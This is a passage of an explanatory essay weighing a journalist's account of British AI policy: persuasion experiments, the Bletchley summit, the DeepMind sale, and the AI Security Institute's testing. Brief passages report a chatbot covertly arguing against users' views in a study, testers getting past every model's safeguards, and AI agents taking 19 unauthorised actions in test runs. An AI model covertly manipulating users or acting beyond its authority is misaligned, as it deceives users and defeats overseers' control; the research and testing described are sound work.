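The next experiments made the models look even more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 typed conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers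 did. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21p, while canvassers raised it by about 7p.

Two findings make this less alarming. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared, so the advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce rather than from unusual insight into people. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, though by then the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. However, participants were very bad at noticing false claims, which persuaded them about as well as true ones.

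In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to what Dunn imagined in 2023. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. Some people's chatbot quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the same followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

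The experiments all found that AI is very persuasive when people argue with it. Their results differ on how much that matters, because few people do so outside a paid study. The covert result comes from one policy, and a one-point shift could still decide a close election if all the chatbots leaned the same way. But the covert result is evidence against the idea that people's views will shift without their noticing while they use the internet.

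There is little evidence from real politics. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes American campaigns using AI to exchange texts with voters before the 2026 midterm elections, sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that the effects found in studies had appeared in real life and concluded that they hadn't. Covert campaigns are hard to detect, so this doesn't prove the effects are absent.

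Dunn's fear seems most justified when it concerns who owns the technology, his usual question. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if every campaign can hire the same persuasive model, power may pass to the company that decides which positions the model will argue for. Dunn's own examples of political influence are uneven. In January 2026 ChatGPT wrongly told a reporter that the United States had not invaded Venezuela, but a model trained before the invasion would make that mistake without anyone intending it. His better example was research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which asked four popular chatbots hundreds of questions about the war in Ukraine. Dunn reported that nearly a fifth of the answers cited Russian state media or sources attributed to Russian intelligence.

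## How did Dunn judge the summit and the AI Safety Institute?

Dunn thought well of the Institute and regarded the summit as roughly the most that Britain could manage. His only known judgement of them is in *The silent coup*, which was published in April 2026, more than two years after Bletchley, and relies largely on officials and advisers who would not be named. He spent a few paragraphs of the very long article on Sunak's time in office and about half a sentence on the summit, so readers have to infer some of his view from what he wrote about the Institute and the 2014 sale of a company.

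### Dunn's account of the Sunak years

Dunn treated Sunak's safety policy as one episode in a longer struggle over who advises ministers. It began with Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, who brought data scientists into Downing Street in 2020 to break the civil service's monopoly on advice. De Zoete, who arranged for AI companies to brief the government on the dangers, had worked with Cummings on the campaign to leave the European Union. Then Altman visited Sunak with the deepfake, apparently of Sunak's own voice. Dunn thought Sunak, who had spent time in Silicon Valley, understood the technology better than most people in Westminster and also understood why it frightened the public.

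Sunak has since told a similar story on the record. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, he traced the Institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street with Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. He recalled that the pace of development was "surprising even to them". They met on 24 May, a month after ministers had announced the taskforce, so the meeting can't explain the whole effort, though it may explain why the taskforce had shifted its focus mostly to risk by September. Either way, the government learned of the danger from companies it would later have to check.

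The former official who told Dunn about Clegg's protest over safety also remembered Clegg calling it "really, really bad". That is one person's memory of a private conversation, but Clegg's public position was similar. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the summit's first day and wrote about it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He placed Clegg and LeCun among the optimists, who thought AI's downsides were fairly mild.

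Meanwhile, officials were quarrelling over who should run AI policy. Dunn listed the new science department, its Office for AI, a minister for AI, the Government Digital Service, several other units and the Institute. They competed for money, staff and influence, and none of them could tell another department what to do. Staff at the digital service thought a minister for AI made as much sense as a minister for email. One source said of the Office for AI, "They published nothing in 2023. Nothing." But the office had published the March white paper jointly with the science department. Dunn repeated the claim without correcting it, though officials are unreliable sources on rivals they are competing with.

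Dunn did not explain why the Institute did better than the bodies around it, but staffing is probably part of the reason. The Institute recruited its roughly 100 employees from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and The Star reports that staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000. Ian Hogarth, the investor who led the taskforce, also reported directly to Sunak. By contrast, a former adviser in the science department told Dunn that people there could not use the AI tools they were writing policy about.

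### Would owning DeepMind have helped?

Dunn thought that Britain's decision to let Google buy DeepMind for £400m in 2014 had limited what Sunak could do. He blamed Clegg, then deputy prime minister, and Vince Cable, then business secretary, for letting go of Britain's one globally important AI company. When ChatGPT arrived, the country had no foundation model of its own, so Sunak "had no choice but to seek a role for Britain as a convener", meaning a country that brings others together to discuss a technology but has no say in how companies develop it.

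Ministers could probably not have stopped the sale of DeepMind. Under the Enterprise Act 2002 they could intervene in a merger only on a few public-interest grounds, such as national security. In most cases the company also needed a British turnover above £70m, or the merger had to produce a large market share. DeepMind had almost no revenue. Parliament did not give ministers broad powers to block foreign purchases of AI companies until 2021. Clegg and Cable had no simple power to block the sale, though they could have asked for a new law or looked for a British buyer.

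An independent DeepMind would also have needed a lot of money. DeepMind lost £477m in 2019, and that year its parent company wrote off £1.1bn that it owed. It's hard to imagine British investors or the Treasury covering losses on that scale for a decade.

Even if DeepMind had stayed British, it would have been a private company in a race with others. Simon Riley, a reader who commented under Dunn's article, pointed out that if Britain had owned DeepMind and told it to pause, OpenAI and Anthropic would have carried on. Dunn's comparison with France has a similar weakness. France has Mistral, which builds its own models, but the French state does not control it, and the strongest models come from American companies. In November 2023 France argued for weaker rules on foundation models in the EU's AI Act, partly to protect Mistral. A leading British AI company might well have made Sunak's government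 even keener to avoid regulation. Dunn also compared DeepMind with the atomic bomb, which Britain began developing first and then let the Americans take over. This comparison is weaker still, because governments ran the bomb projects from the start.

British ownership of DeepMind would have made some difference, though. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for more independence, and Google turned them down in 2021. A company's nationality also mattered in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the Institute until the American government had tested them. An official told Politico this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*), a reason that would not have applied to a British DeepMind.

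Dunn was right that Britain lost some bargaining power through the sale, but "no choice" is an overstatement, because the EU also passed rules for models it did not own.

### What others made of the summit in 2023

Freddie Hayward had made Dunn's argument about the limits of convening in the same magazine more than two years earlier. In *Voters don’t share Rishi Sunak’s easy-going approach to AI*, written on the second day of the summit, he credited British diplomacy with getting the United States, the EU and China to sign the Declaration. But he thought it made post-Brexit Britain sound like "the next Geneva, Vienna or Reykjavik", where bigger nations come to carve up the world. Hayward put less of the blame on history than Dunn did. He compared Sunak's plan to wait and see with the failure to regulate banks in the 2000s and social media in the 2010s.

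Gill, at the Institute for Government, was pleased with the practical results, especially the testing agreement and the permanent Institute. He wrote that two weeks earlier they would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes". He warned that British influence might already have peaked, and advised ministers to aim for a useful role in future discussions. He was right about diplomatic influence. France hosted the third summit in February 2025 and put much more emphasis on investment and opportunity, and Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration.

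Martin was the most positive of the four. In his essay for the Blavatnik School of Government, he called the summit a very good idea, on the whole very well executed, and argued that the alternative was no summit at all. Governments had held no such discussion about security when engineers were building the internet, and people were still suffering the consequences. But he expected countries such as India, Nigeria and Brazil to want a greater say, and worried that new rules might entrench the companies that were already dominant. He also feared that talk of extinction would draw effort away from ordinary dangers, as when governments prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" while criminals used basic software flaws to steal data on an industrial scale.

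Three weeks later Sarah Dawood, in *Will Labour grasp the opportunities of new technology?*, wrote that people remembered the image of Sunak putting "softball questions" to Musk. She noted that Sunak never used the word "regulation" in his speech at the summit. Kirsty Innes, of the think tank Labour Together, told her that Labour wanted to improve people's lives now rather than dwell on "what might happen in 50 years' time".

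The harshest criticism came before the summit opened, in an open letter to Sunak on 30 October. The Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter, and more than 100 organisations and individuals signed it. They called the summit a missed opportunity that had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. They gave examples of present harm, such as people being sacked by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan, and objected that a handful of big companies were gaining even more power.

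Dunn shares their concern about corporate power, which runs through *The silent coup*. He doesn't share the complaint about priorities, and he never suggests in the article that Sunak spent too much effort on extreme risks. He is also kinder to Sunak than Hayward or Dawood were, and much kinder than he himself was in March 2023, when he saw no chance of effective regulation from any minister. By 2026 he could compare Sunak's caution with nearly two years of Labour's enthusiasm for AI.

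### Does testing give Britain a say?

Dunn called the Institute "still regarded as a global leader", and the evidence supports him. The Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, puts its funding at £66m a year. Its American counterpart gets about an eighth as much, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Sunak had promised tests for bias as well as extreme risks, but when the Institute was renamed, Labour ministers announced that it would not focus on bias.

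The Institute tested 16 models in its first year and had tested more than 30 by December 2025. According to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), its testers got past the safeguards of every model, though doing so took them 40 times longer than it once had. These safeguard failures may be the Institute's most important finding. In the spring of 2026, the testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

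The Institute passes such results to the companies, which try to fix the weakness and report back. "They actually strengthen their system with us," Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks the models, told the New York Times. If Davies is right, the Institute has had a small say in how companies develop the technology, more than a convener has.

But a company can release its model whatever the Institute finds. The Institute's researchers don't learn how companies train their best models. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung stressed that its tests are not "government safety certificates". They wrote in November 2024, when Ilott was director, that the government planned to put the Institute on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. Two years later the Institute still had no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

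Ministers had reasons to act sooner. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Later that month the Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 122 runs of its own cyber-security tests, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. It found no harm outside the tests. Narayan, the AI minister, said in ITPro's *Reports* that he would look at regulation if it seemed useful but did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism".

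In April the Institute was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos model. The mechanism broke down in September, when Anthropic did not give the Institute Mythos 5.1 after a request from the White House. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration then changed its mind. By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, the Institute regained access after 17 days, and on 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that the Institute was testing the latest models again.

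The 17-day gap was short, but it showed that British testing depends on the American government's permission as well as the companies' goodwill. A British law might not have helped much, because Anthropic would still have had to choose which government's wishes to follow. The gap is the best evidence for Dunn's view of Britain's position, and it came five months after he published that view.

The Institute may have had more influence over British ministers than over American companies. In late November 2026 its two directors, Nate Burnikell and de Zoete, wrote to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to MPs, according to The Straits Times'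 *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). De Zoete, who had brought the companies' warnings to Downing Street, had needed executives to tell the government about the risk in 2022, but he could now draw on the state's own tests, much as Sunak had hoped.

Burnham's main response was to call for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain leads in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

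### From danger to savings

Between Sunak's summit and Burnham's warning, Starmer's government saw AI mainly as a source of growth and savings. Dunn dates this view to a cabinet meeting in November 2024, when Labour ministers had been in office for a few months and were facing budget cuts. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, introduced Hassabis, who had briefed Sunak on the existential threat the year before. Hassabis told the cabinet that AI could make the economy grow and take over much of the civil service's administrative work. Case, who was there, told Dunn that ministers thought, "This is the way out of this problem."

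The Tony Blair Institute, funded mainly by the foundation of the American software billionaire Larry Ellison, estimated in 2024 that AI could save the government £37bn a year. It based this partly on asking a language model, GPT-4, which public-sector tasks AI could do. The following year Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, spoke of "a £45bn jackpot". Dunn presented this as an estimate for AI, but it covered the full digitisation of public services, including routine work such as moving forms online. Both figures were forecasts. Matt Clifford, who advised Sunak and then Starmer on AI, had warned that savings would come only from "ripping up" and rebuilding parts of the state. According to Dunn, the cabinet did not discuss what that would involve.

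Dunn makes the change look sharper than it was. Sunak had sold safety as a way to attract investment, and in the same month as the summit his government set up the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a team that builds AI tools for public services. Starmer kept the Institute and funded it. But the priorities did change. On the day ministers renamed the Institute, they announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services, so the government became a possible customer of a company whose products it was testing.

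Several people who shaped the 2023 policy later went to work for AI companies. Clifford took a lobbying job at Anthropic in 2026 while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called that a clear conflict of interest. Hogarth, by contrast, had sold a stake in Anthropic when he joined the government, before the company's value rose more than a hundredfold.

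Sunak became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, and said he would give his pay to a charity he had founded with his wife. Dunn had joked about a Silicon Valley job for Sunak in his short story before the summit, and Gill had mentioned speculation about one the week after it. There is no evidence that hope of a job influenced Sunak's policy in 2023. But when he defended voluntary testing to Olson in November 2025, he had recently started advising one of the companies whose models the Institute tests.
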